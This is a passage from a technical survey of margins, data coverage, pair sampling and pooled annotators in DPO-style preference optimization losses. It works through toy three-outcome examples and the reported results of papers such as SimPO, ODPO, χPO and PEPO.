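This explains much of the uneven smoothing. On the two-peaked density, the log-density at 2.5 exceeds that at 10 by about 28, but the best gap for that pair alone is δ, which is at most 2 in the sweep. The hinge therefore shrinks large gaps. It also stretches small ones, since the best gap is still δ for a pair with a true gap of 0.04.

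### Three outcomes at once

With several outcomes, the gaps can't all equal δ, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. In the running example, with p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), uniformly drawn pairs and λ = 0, these two smaller gaps both become δ and the gap between A and C becomes 2δ.

To check this, suppose both neighbouring gaps are just below δ. Widening the gap between A and B lowers the loss on that pair at a rate of 2 × 2/3 − 1, or 1/3. It raises the loss on A and C at a rate of 1 − 6/7, or 1/7, because their gap is already greater than δ. Widening the gap between A and B therefore lowers the overall loss until that gap reaches δ, after which both losses rise. The same holds for B and C, with rates of 1/2 and 1/7.

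The next table gives the optimum for each setting in the sweep by Dumoulin and colleagues, applied to three outcomes. The reference policy is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which affects the optimum only when λ is 1.

| δ | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 0.25 | (0.42, 0.33, 0.25) | (0.36, 0.36, 0.28) |
| 0.5 | (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) | (0.40, 0.36, 0.24) |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) | (0.47, 0.36, 0.17) |
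| 2 | (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) | (0.55, 0.36, 0.10) |

With λ = 0 and δ = 1, the policy happens to be fairly close to p*. An annotator with much stronger preferences, p* = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), leads to exactly the same policy, so the loss preserves the order of the outcomes but not the ratios between their probabilities.

The optimum may not even preserve the annotator's order of preference. If p* is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the annotator prefers A to C only five times in seven, so widening their gap past δ raises the loss on that pair at a rate of 2/7. This is faster than the loss falls from widening either of the other gaps. The gap between A and C therefore stops at δ, and all of it lies between A and B. At δ = 1 the optimum is (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), which ties B and C although the annotator prefers B to C three times in five.

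Tang and colleagues connect losses like the hinge to a classical result about classifiers, which is roughly that a convex loss with a negative slope at zero can identify the more likely label. This is true of a pair considered alone, but the tie shows that it can fail when pairs share outcomes and each outcome has only one score.

Dumoulin and colleagues' explanation of the smoothing, that δ bounds the difference in log-probability between any two observations, does not always hold. It holds for p* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but in the running example the log-probabilities of A and C differ by 2δ.

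The λ column behaves as described. When the target texts are samples from the reference policy, the second term of the loss equals λ KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant, the same penalty that appears in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. This penalty moves probability back towards C at every positive δ. But the hinge pushes with constant strength until a gap reaches δ, so at λ = 1 the penalty balances it when the outer gap is about 1.75. Surprisingly, raising δ above that value has no effect. Someone who tested only δ from 2 to 10 at this λ would wrongly conclude that the margin does not matter.

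Dumoulin and colleagues also list the preferred responses as an option for the target text. In this testbed, the preferred responses have the distribution (0.51, 0.36, 0.13), so using them would make λ pull the policy towards that distribution instead of the reference.

A later variant of the hinge, which Dumoulin and colleagues take from work on rejection sampling, replaces g with the log-ratio gap h. With λ = 0 and δ = 1, its optimum in the running example is (0.53, 0.29, 0.18), so the reference policy now affects the result. Tang and colleagues write this hinge as max(0, 1 − βh), which is β times max(0, 1/β − h). The target margin is then 1/β, so β sets both the margin and the regularisation strength.

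### SimPO's constant margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, put a constant margin inside the logistic loss. SimPO drops the reference policy and uses the average log-probability per token, so that length has less influence. If a(y) is that average, the loss on a pair is

−log σ( βa(y_w) − βa(y_l) − γ ).

It might seem that γ works like δ, but the logistic curve has no point at which the loss reaches zero. Let z be β times the difference in average log-probability between y1 and y2. If y1 wins with probability q, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

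q σ(γ − z) = (1 − q) σ(γ + z).

With γ = 0, the solution is the annotator's log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). A positive γ widens the gap by an amount that grows with q but never exceeds γ.

The table compares the best gap for a single pair under four losses, with a uniform reference policy, one-token responses and β = 1. The target in IPO's squared loss, 1/(2τ), is set to 1.

| Probability that y1 wins | Logistic, no margin | SimPO, γ = 1 | Hinge, δ = 1 | IPO, target 1 |
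|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2/3 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.10 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5.59 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | 1 or more | 1 |

Only the hinge discards the strength of a preference entirely. IPO's two-sided target preserves some of it, because recorded wins for y1 pull the gap towards 1 and recorded losses pull it towards −1, while SimPO exaggerates it. In the last row, where one response always wins, SimPO's gap keeps growing as DPO's does, because γ does not stop it.

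In the three-outcome testbed with β = 1, SimPO's optimum is p* when γ is 0 and (0.72, 0.24, 0.04) when γ is 1. The margin sharpens the distribution without changing the order of the outcomes. The reference policy affects neither optimum, so a SimPO policy can stay near its starting point only if training stops early or something outside the loss restrains it. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models with keeping the policy close.

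Their results on language models follow a similar pattern. As γ increased, the model ranked a growing share of held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses. Removing the margin entirely cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral base model, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% for the instruction-tuned version.

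Meng and colleagues justify the margin by analogy with classifiers, which often generalise better when training separates the classes widely. A table of three probabilities cannot test whether the margin improves generalisation, because it has no unseen responses. It can show the margin's drawback, which is that the policy overstates the annotator's preferences.

### Margins that differ between pairs

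A constant margin treats a choice between two nearly equal answers like a choice between a helpful answer and a toxic one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed ODPO, which subtracts a larger offset when the reward gap is larger. The loss is

−log σ(βh − Δ), with Δ = α f(score(y_w) − score(y_l)),

where f is an increasing function and α is a scale factor. Setting α to zero gives DPO.

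The effect of the offset depends on how the annotator labels the pairs. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry rule, the scores are the true rewards and f leaves the difference unchanged. The offset is then negative when the worse response wins, and the optimal βh for each pair is (1 + α) times the reward gap. DPO has the same optimum with β divided by 1 + α, so under these conditions the offset adds nothing that tuning β could not. In the running example, ODPO with β = 1 and α = 1 ends at (0.69, 0.26, 0.05), the same as DPO with β = 0.5.

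Amini and colleagues worked under different conditions. In their experiments the response with the higher score always won, so the labels were deterministic and the loss has no finite optimum with or without an offset. What the offset changes is the path of training. For two outcomes with separate logits, the calculation for early stopping now gives

βh ≈ Δ + log(2β²t)

late in training, where t is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. At any given time, pairs with a larger offset are further apart by the difference in their offsets.

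In their main experiments, f was the logarithm, so the offset was negative for any reward gap below 1. For the film reviews, a sentiment classifier gave negative reviews a reward of at most 0.5 and positive reviews at least 1.5, so the offset was negative whenever both reviews expressed the same sentiment. At the start of training, when h is zero, the gradient on a pair with reward gap d is scaled by d/(1 + d). This factor is 0.01 for two reviews whose rewards differ by 0.01 and 0.67 for two whose rewards differ by 2. In DPO, it is 0.5 for every pair. Much of the offset's effect may come from training less on pairs with nearly equal rewards, rather than from requiring a wider separation on the others.

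The experiments do favour ODPO. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs of reviews, varied β, and looked for the runs with the best trade-off between positive sentiment and divergence from the starting model. ODPO produced all of the best runs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs and 66% of them with 7,500. On summarisation, with 100 test prompts, its win rate against DPO ranged from 48% to 62%, depending on the sampling temperature.

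In one ODPO comparison, models that used the logarithm of the reward difference d in the offset reached a reward of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4. Models that used d itself, which is never negative, needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. This fits the idea that reweighting accounts for much of ODPO's benefit, but the logarithm also makes every offset smaller, and that alone could reduce the divergence. A toy testbed could separate the two explanations by comparing ODPO with a version of DPO that has no offset and weights each pair by d/(1 + d).

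Other methods adjust the margin without a score for each response. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) replaces SimPO's constant margin with one that varies by pair. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-Instruct from 29.3% to 31.2%.

### The reference policy as a margin

DPO already has a margin that varies by pair, if one looks at it the right way. Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, rewrites the quantity inside the logistic function as

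β log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − κ log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ).

We write κ for the second coefficient, which Cho calls γ, because γ also denotes SimPO's margin, a different quantity. DPO sets κ equal to β. The second term then acts as a margin that is positive when the reference policy ranks the pair correctly and negative when it does not.

Cho analyses this by replacing the logistic loss with a hinge. When κ is large, a pair that the reference ranks wrongly has a large negative margin, so the hinge loss is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Training then mostly widens the gaps on pairs that the reference already ranked correctly. When κ is zero, the policy learns from exactly the pairs it gets wrong. Cho calls the large-κ behaviour "a weird way to regularize learning" and suspects that DPO's success owes more to luck and tuning than to its derivation.

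Ordinary DPO learns from every pair from the start of training, because its logistic loss starts at log 2, where its slope is half its maximum. Cho infers that DPO would learn very little, but that argument depends heavily on Cho's hinge, which is initially exactly zero when κ = β.

The three-outcome testbed shows when the worry is justified. With Bradley-Terry labels, the optimum of Cho's general form is

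π ∝ π_ref^(κ/β) · p*^(1/β).

The reference policy ranks all three pairs wrongly. With β = κ = 1, the optimum is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19), and DPO corrects all three. With κ = 3, the optimum is (0.19, 0.32, 0.49), and all three are still wrong. Cho's description is therefore accurate for large κ but not for DPO at this β.

Cho ran no experiment, but Dumoulin and colleagues checked part of this family on their two-peaked density. That part is the weighted geometric mean, which results from setting κ to β − 1.

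### Tuning β and γ together

Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 for SimPO. Finding the right combination usually takes a grid search, partly because very different settings can produce almost the same policy. In the toy testbed, SimPO's optimum is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) with γ = 0 and β = 1, and it is the same to two decimal places with γ = 1 and β = 1.6. A larger margin widens the gaps, and a larger β narrows them again.

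*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the data and describes β as a filter as well as a scale. Leaving γ aside, the gradient on a pair whose average log-probabilities differ by d is βσ(−βd). When β rises from 5 to 10, the gradient falls from 0.38 to 0.07 at d = 0.5 but rises from 4.6 to 9.9 at d = −0.5. The larger β therefore nearly filters out pairs that the model already separates well, while roughly doubling the gradient on pairs that it ranks incorrectly.

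Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on pairs with small and large reward gaps. On the low-gap data, lowering γ from 6 to 3 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 46.9% to 49.5%. On the high-gap data, the same changes lowered the win rate slightly, from 31.5% to 30.7% to 30.2%. They conclude that the right γ depends on the reward gaps in the data.

The experiment changed β along with the data, using 2 for the low-gap data and 10 for the high-gap data. The margin in units of average log-probability is γ/β, which fell from 3 to 0.5 for the low-gap data and only from 0.6 to 0.1 for the high-gap data. A margin of 3 means that a typical token of the preferred response should be about 20 times as probable as one of the rejected response, which would be a harsh requirement on any data. The low-gap data may be more sensitive to the margin, but they may also look that way only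 because the experiment tested them over a much wider range.

Margins are also hard to compare between papers because their units differ. SimPO's recommended settings give a γ/β between 0.2 and 0.75 per token. For responses of 40 tokens, that is a difference of 8 to 30 in total log-probability, while SLiC-HF's margin of 1 applies to the whole response.

ξ-DPO, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, removes β by using a ratio,

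m = ( a(y_w) − a(y_l) ) / | a(y_w) + a(y_l) |,

which always lies between −1 and 1. Training minimises the squared distance between m and a target ξ, but almost ignores pairs that have already passed the target. The experimenter sets ξ to a high quantile of m under the starting model: the 95th percentile for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data. The resulting targets ranged from 0.28 to 0.9. These values are less alike than they look. At ξ = 0.28, the average log-probability of the rejected response should be 1.8 times as far below zero as that of the preferred one, and at ξ = 0.9 it should be 19 times as far.

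On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO on all four models (33.2% against 30.2% on Mistral-Instruct, for example). Moving the quantile from 90% to 95% on low-gap data changed the win rate by only 1.1 points. Choosing a quantile is easier than searching a grid of β and γ values, although the experimenter still has to decide whether their data is low-gap.

When Fan and colleagues used a two-sided target, which pulls every pair's gap to ξ even if it has already passed ξ, the win rate of one Llama 3 model fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before preference training. On small testbeds, a two-sided target gives IPO a finite optimum when one response always wins. These findings are compatible because a finite optimum can still be a poor policy if the target is too low or if pulling gaps back damages the model in other ways. Only about 5% of pairs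 start above a target at the 95th percentile, so most of the damage presumably came from pairs that passed it during training. Recording how many pairs exceed the target at each step would test this.

### Do margins have a theoretical basis?

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to derive margins from proper losses instead of adding them by hand. A proper loss is one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. They prove that adding a constant to one part of a proper loss leaves it proper, and that this constant shifts the resulting loss curve sideways, as γ does in SimPO.

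Zhou and colleagues' theory requires γ to be zero or positive, because a negative γ would make the probabilities of the two possible preferences sum to more than one. With a margin, the model's probability that y1 beats y2 is σ(z − γ), and its probability that y2 beats y1 is σ(−z − γ). If γ = 1 and the two responses are equally good (z = 0), each probability is 0.27 and they sum to 0.54. Zhou and colleagues allow for annotators who decline to choose, which would account for the other 0.46.

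However, ordinary preference datasets record a winner for every pair, so a model that allows abstentions does not match them. Suppose the annotator picks y1 over y2 two thirds of the time. At SimPO's optimum for γ = 1, the model gives y1 a 55% chance of winning, y2 a 10% chance, and abstention a 35% chance. The model's odds of y1 beating y2 are 5.5 to 1, while the annotator's are 2 to 1. The theory shows that a loss with a margin can belong to a coherent family of choice models, but not that such a loss recovers the preferences in a dataset without abstentions.

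The same framework excludes losses that fall and then rise, such as IPO's. Zhou and colleagues fine-tune a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to compare non-convex losses in what they call a toy experiment, but they do not vary the margin.

### Designing a margin sweep

Researchers have tested only some of these margins on a known distribution.

| Margin | Known distribution | Language models |
|---|---|---|
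| δ in SLiC-HF | Sweep by Dumoulin and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues, with a margin of 1 |
| γ in SimPO | 32 classes, best of 12 settings (Won and colleagues) | Sweep by Meng and colleagues |
| IPO's two-sided target | Three actions and the two-peaked density | Baseline in Meng and colleagues |
| Cho's reference margin | Only κ = β and κ = β − 1 | Only κ = β, which is DPO |
| Offset in ODPO | None in the original paper | Amini and colleagues |
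| ξ in ξ-DPO | None in the original paper | Fan and colleagues |

Won and colleagues compared methods at their best settings, so their test does not show what γ does. To show this, a sweep over γ needs at least two annotators who rank the responses in the same order but have different reward gaps, such as p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). If the trained policy is the same for both, as with the hinge, the target margin has replaced the information about preference strength. If the policies differ, the experimenter can plot the final gap on each pair against the true reward gap to see how the loss has distorted the gaps.

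For SimPO, the sweep should cross every γ with every β on both annotators to separate the two explanations of the Pythia result. If the ratio γ/β is what matters, the low-gap and high-gap data should respond alike at the same ratio.

Each setting of the margin also needs a run with one-sided labels, as in a sweep over β. The hinge needs a second run that starts from a policy with large gaps.

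## How to vary the pairs compared and the annotators who judge them

Most of the calculations so far assume that the data include every pair of outcomes equally often and that one annotator judges them all. Real preference data rarely meet either condition. On a testbed, the experimenter can violate one condition at a time and see how much worse the results get.

### Outcomes that the data leave out

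If the annotator in the three-outcome testbed judges only A against B, DPO at β = 1 learns the right ratio between these two and nothing about C. Each gradient step raises the logit of A by as much as it lowers the logit of B and leaves C's logit unchanged. Training ends at (0.28, 0.21, 0.50), while the correct policy is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19). *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that a policy minimising the DPO loss on such data remains a minimiser if one scales the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same factor and distributes the remaining probability among the other responses in any way.

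The usual measure of coverage compares a policy with the distribution that produced the responses in the data, π_data:

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_data(y).

If the testbed's pairs come from the reference policy, the coefficient is 1/0.2, or 5, for the policy that always answers A and 2 for the policy that always answers C. A policy with a large coefficient relies on responses that are rare in the data, so its estimated reward is less trustworthy.

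Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to deal with this problem. They want a guarantee that the trained policy will be nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. DPO's guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if nobody would want that policy. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty, which grows with C(π), to the KL penalty.

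The change matters most for responses with a high estimated reward. With β = 0.1, if one response's estimated reward is 1 higher than another's, DPO can multiply the ratio of their probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000. Under χPO, a response's probability can rise to at most roughly 11 times its reference value (1 + 1/β).

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four actions, which we call baseline, good, bad and other. Their true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. The learner knows that one of two reward functions is correct: the true one, or one that swaps the rewards of the good and bad actions. With ten pairs, the reference policy gives the good and bad actions a probability of 0.05 each. About 12% of datasets then contain neither action, and both reward functions fit such a dataset equally well. If the learner picks the wrong one, solving for the two policies at β = 0.1 gives these results:

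| Policy | Baseline | Good | Bad | Other | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

DPO puts almost all of its probability on an action that no annotator has judged. χPO has the same error in its reward estimate, but still learns a policy better than the reference policy.

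Tuning β considerably narrows the difference between DPO and χPO. DPO reaches an expected reward of 0.34 at its best β, around 0.55, while χPO reaches 0.37 with β at about 0.15. The claim by Huang and colleagues is about what happens as the dataset grows. Even with its best β, DPO then catches up with the baseline action far more slowly than χPO does. The example also depends on the learner having to choose between two complete reward functions. If each action had its own logit, gradient descent would have left the bad action's logit at its initial value.

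### When another model wrote the responses

χPO uses the reference policy as its guide to what the data cover. That works if the reference policy produced the responses, but developers often train on responses written by other models, whose probabilities they can't look up. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method for this case called PEPO. It splits the pairs into several subsets and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, with a small shift in the loss that makes the estimates more cautious. For every response it then takes the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns, after a correction that puts them on a common scale, and rescales the results to add up to one. A response that did well in one subset by luck will probably do badly in another, so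 the minimum removes it.

Their three-armed experiment separates the two situations. The rewards are random, with means of 1, 1.5 and 1 and variances of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the second action is best. In both runs the data distribution is (0.04, 0.93, 0.03).

In the first run, where the data distribution is known and also serves as the reference policy, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. The second action is the best and has a coverage coefficient of 1.08, while the other two have coefficients of 25 and 33. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from this distribution, about 86% of the pairs compare the second action with itself and contain no information. In a sample of 50 pairs, the third action would be compared with the second only about three times. If the mean rewards are treated as fixed, the third action would win at least two of three such comparisons about a third of the time,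 and DPO with a small β would then favour it heavily.

In the second run, the learner doesn't know the data distribution, and the reference policy is (0.00025, 0.00025, 0.9995). Barla and colleagues report that DPO and χPO fail, while PEPO finds the best action once it has enough data. DPO fails for the same reason as before. χPO fails because the best action is so rare under the reference policy that the method treats its high estimated reward as unreliable, even though that action is the best-tested of the three.

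At the experiment's β of 0.001, a learner that knew the mean rewards exactly would choose the second action almost every time with DPO, but only about 12% of the time with χPO. More data would therefore fix DPO's failure but not χPO's, because χPO's penalty pushes the policy away from that action.

Each policy in PEPO trains on only a fraction of the data, and in a separate test with 20 actions, three subsets worked best and larger numbers slowed learning. The proof covers only the tabular case, with finitely many prompts and responses. Llama trained on responses from a mixed pool of other models had a win rate against the starting model of 76.1% with PEPO and 70.7% with χPO. This fits the explanation, but only the three-action test cleanly compares known and unknown data distributions.

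### Reward gaps and connected comparisons

The comparisons can be poor even when every outcome appears in the data. If 98% of the pairs in the three-outcome testbed compare A with B, 1% compare B with C, and 1% compare A with C, all three outcomes appear, but only 2% of the pairs connect C to the others.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this idea into a number. Take two candidate reward functions and let d be the difference between them. Their connectivity is the smallest possible value of

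average of (d(y) − d(y′))² over the compared pairs / variance of d over the test responses.

Connectivity is small when two reward functions can disagree strongly about the responses that matter but make nearly the same predictions on the pairs in the data. In the testbed, with the three outcomes equally common in the test, connectivity is 3 for uniformly drawn pairs and 0.09 for the lopsided data. The low value comes from a difference d between reward functions that raises A and B together relative to C.

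The other factor is the reward gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. An error in an estimated gap cannot reverse the order of two responses if it is smaller than the true gap. From this they derive a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least

P(reward gap ≥ k) − c / (k² × connectivity),

where c shrinks as the dataset grows and is larger for more flexible models.

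To test the bound, Pukdee and colleagues made a synthetic problem with 16 items, each used as both a prompt and a possible response. A small random network assigned true rewards between −1 and 1, and they trained a second network of the same design on the comparisons. They ran each setting with five seeds.

They first replaced each prompt's rewards with evenly spaced values, keeping the responses in the same order but making neighbouring ones always differ by 0.125. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, mostly on the pairs whose rewards had been closest together, and the advantage faded as the data grew. Even with a gap of 0.125, an annotator picks the better response only 53% of the time, which explains why ranking near-ties takes so much data.

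Next they kept the rewards fixed and varied the rejected responses from very poor through random to very good. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity consistently came with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is expected of a worst-case measure, since the two reward functions that the data fail to separate may both be far from the true one.

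In a third experiment they chose the rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy when they had scaled the rewards up, but not when they had scaled them down, because the reward gaps were then too small for better-connected data to help. A testbed should therefore vary the reward scale and the choice of pairs together, since someone who tests only one reward scale could easily conclude that the choice of pairs doesn't matter.

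The evidence from real data is more limited. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

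SHP beats the first two despite its smaller gaps, which supports the role of connectivity. But HH-RLHF is no more accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF, even though it has larger gaps and higher connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data.

### Speed and sampling

Poorly connected comparisons also slow training. Near the optimum, gradient descent on the DPO loss is only as fast as its slowest direction, and that speed depends on how often each pair appears in the data and how unpredictable its result is. With one logit per outcome and β = 1, the slowest direction in the testbed takes about 32 times as long to converge with the lopsided pairs as with uniform ones. For the same number of pairs, the largest statistical error is five to six times as large. The optimum doesn't change, so a run that stops early may look like a failure of the loss when the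 cause is the choice of pairs.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a rule for how a single DPO step changes a response's probability. The probability rises if the response wins more often against its opponents in the data than the current policy predicts, and falls if it wins less often. The size of the change also depends on how often the response appears. The paper concludes that more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the training signal.

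The rule is a useful guide, but it treats each response in isolation, and probabilities have to add up to one. When the testbed starts from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with uniformly drawn pairs, B wins 54% of its comparisons while the untrained policy predicts 50%, so by the rule its probability should rise. But it falls on the first step because A gains more. The advice about quality also has limits. The lopsided dataset consists almost entirely of the two better responses, yet training on it is slow because only 2% of its pairs include C.

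### When the sampling changes the right answer

IPO's optimum depends on how often each pair appears in the data, unlike DPO's under the Bradley-Terry rule. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how much harm this dependence can do.

If an annotator prefers response A to B and A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time, A beats both rivals. But when responses are drawn uniformly, A's win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.66, so IPO with a uniform reference policy ranks B first. IPO ranks A first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the sampled responses. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank a response that beats all others first for every set of preferences. Some distribution does so for any particular set, but finding it requires knowing the preferences.

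Changing how pairs are sampled can alter the gaps between responses but not their order if preferences strengthen steadily along the ranking, so that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. Every Bradley-Terry annotator satisfies this condition. Under a further condition on the preferences, drawing more pairs from the top of the ranking widens the gaps between the best responses. In the testbed, replacing uniform sampling with sampling from p* raises the difference in win rate between A and B from 0.147 to 0.161.

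These effects can build up when each round's policy supplies the responses for the next. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, and all the responses come from the latest policy, IPO with a fixed uniform reference never settles when τ is below about 0.14. The policy keeps shifting towards whichever response beats its current most probable one. If preferences are consistent, repeated rounds instead concentrate probability on the top response. If each round also uses the latest policy as its reference, the probability of every other response eventually falls towards zero.

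Chen and colleagues ran simulations on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, using 118 cyclic sets of four responses and 4,924 consistent ones. More aggressive updates increased oscillation in the cyclic sets and concentration in the consistent ones. However, the researchers built each preference by picking a rating attribute at random for each pair, so the number of cycles is weak evidence of how often real annotators produce them.

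### Averaging over the policy's own samples

Cho, in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, argues that the problem lies in the average itself. DPO averages its loss over pairs from a fixed distribution, but what matters is how the trained policy ranks the responses it actually produces. Cho therefore proposes averaging over pairs drawn from the current policy. If ℓ is the DPO loss on a pair, the gradient of the new objective is

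E[ ∇ℓ + ℓ ∇( log π(y) + log π(y′) ) ].

The first term is the usual DPO gradient on fresh samples. The second appears because changing the policy also changes which pairs it draws. Minimising the objective shifts probability from high-loss pairs to low-loss ones. Cho considers the second term extremely important, since it should keep the policy among responses it has learned to rank.

Cho offers no experiment, but Cho's objective has a problem on the three-outcome testbed. A pair can have a low loss simply because its result is easy to predict, and A against C is the easiest pair to predict. The objective therefore rewards the policy for producing C, the annotator's least favourite response, alongside A. At β = 1, the correct DPO policy scores 0.607, while a policy that answers A 61% of the time, C 39% of the time and never B gets a better score of 0.564.

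Dropping the second term avoids this. The learner still draws pairs from its current policy, but treats them as fixed data at each step. The correct policy is then still a stationary point, because the expected DPO gradient on every pair is zero there. Most experiments with bandits and language models that report benefits from fresh samples work this way.

Cho also suggests reusing old pairs, weighting each by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it, but warns that the weights quickly become erratic. If every token of a 100-token response has become 5% more likely, that response alone multiplies the pair's weight by about 130.

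### Iced coffee, hot coffee

Changing the annotators can do more damage than changing the pairs. Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrate this by treating the numbers from −10 to 10 as coffee temperatures. One annotator likes iced coffee, and their implicit preference distribution is the narrow peak at −2.5. The other likes hot coffee, and their distribution is the broad peak at 2.5. For each pair of coffees, they pick the first annotator with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6, then record which coffee was preferred but not who judged the pair.

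It is tempting to think that this is equivalent to the earlier experiment, in which one annotator had a density with both peaks. The weights and the peaks are identical, but the averaging happens at a different stage. The single annotator averages the two densities and then chooses:

P(x beats y) = p*(x) / (p*(x) + p*(y)), with p* = 0.4 p₁ + 0.6 p₂.

With two annotators, each chooses first, and the data average their choices:

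P(x beats y) = 0.4 p₁(x) / (p₁(x) + p₁(y)) + 0.6 p₂(x) / (p₂(x) + p₂(y)).

The difference is large when one of the coffees is lukewarm.

| Comparison | One annotator with two peaks | Two annotators, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 beats 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| −2.5 beats 0 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 beats 0 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

Someone who enjoys both iced and hot coffee almost always rejects a lukewarm cup. In the pooled data, hot-coffee drinkers always choose a lukewarm cup over an iced one because they dislike it less, and iced-coffee drinkers always choose it over a hot one for the same reason.

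Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on the two annotators' pooled labels using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The model put its probability between the regions that each annotator liked, so its outputs suited neither of them.

When pairs are drawn uniformly, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model ranks outcomes by their win rates, so the location of the new peak can be calculated in advance. In the pooled data, the win rate is highest at about 1.25, where it is 78%, compared with 69% at −2.5, 76% at 0 and 75% at 2.5.

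The Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks candidates by how many comparisons they win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines hidden contexts according to the Borda count. On this view, the coffee model's ranking is the correct result of a vote, although nobody intended to hold one. A temperature of 1.25 also beats −2.5, 0 and 2.5 head to head, with between 55% and 60% of the votes. Choosing it may be defensible if the café must serve everyone the same drink, but it is a poor choice if the café could serve two drinks.

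No reward function reproduces the pooled choices exactly, so minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives the closest approximation on the training pairs. Pukdee and colleagues altered an annotator's choice probabilities so that no reward function could fit them, while keeping the best approximation the same. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards approached the same target with both the original and the altered annotator. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original annotator, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered one. An experimenter who checks only whether the rewards have converged would miss this poorer fit.

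### Separating the annotators without their names

Dumoulin and colleagues repaired the coffee model by giving it the same structure as the data. They made two copies of the starting policy, π₁ and π₂, added a little random noise so that the copies could drift apart, and predicted each choice with

P(x beats y) = w₁ π₁(x) / (π₁(x) + π₁(y)) + w₂ π₂(x) / (π₂(x) + π₂(y)),

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to one. The loss stayed the same. One copy learned the iced-coffee peak and the other the hot-coffee peak, and the weighted sum of the two recovered the overall density, although the data never said who had made which choice.

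This repair works only if the choices contain enough information to separate the annotators, and the three-outcome testbed is too small for that. Its data determine three probabilities, one for each pair. Two annotators with two free probabilities each, plus the weight, make five unknowns. Four outcomes give six known probabilities for seven unknowns, and five outcomes give ten for nine. A test of this repair therefore needs at least five outcomes, and the coffee experiment has a continuum of them.

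The method also requires knowing how many groups of annotators there are. Dumoulin and colleagues call it naive for that reason. They suggest recording an identifier for each annotator, or characteristics such as age and location that might predict their tastes, and training the model with that information as an input.

### Short and long sentences

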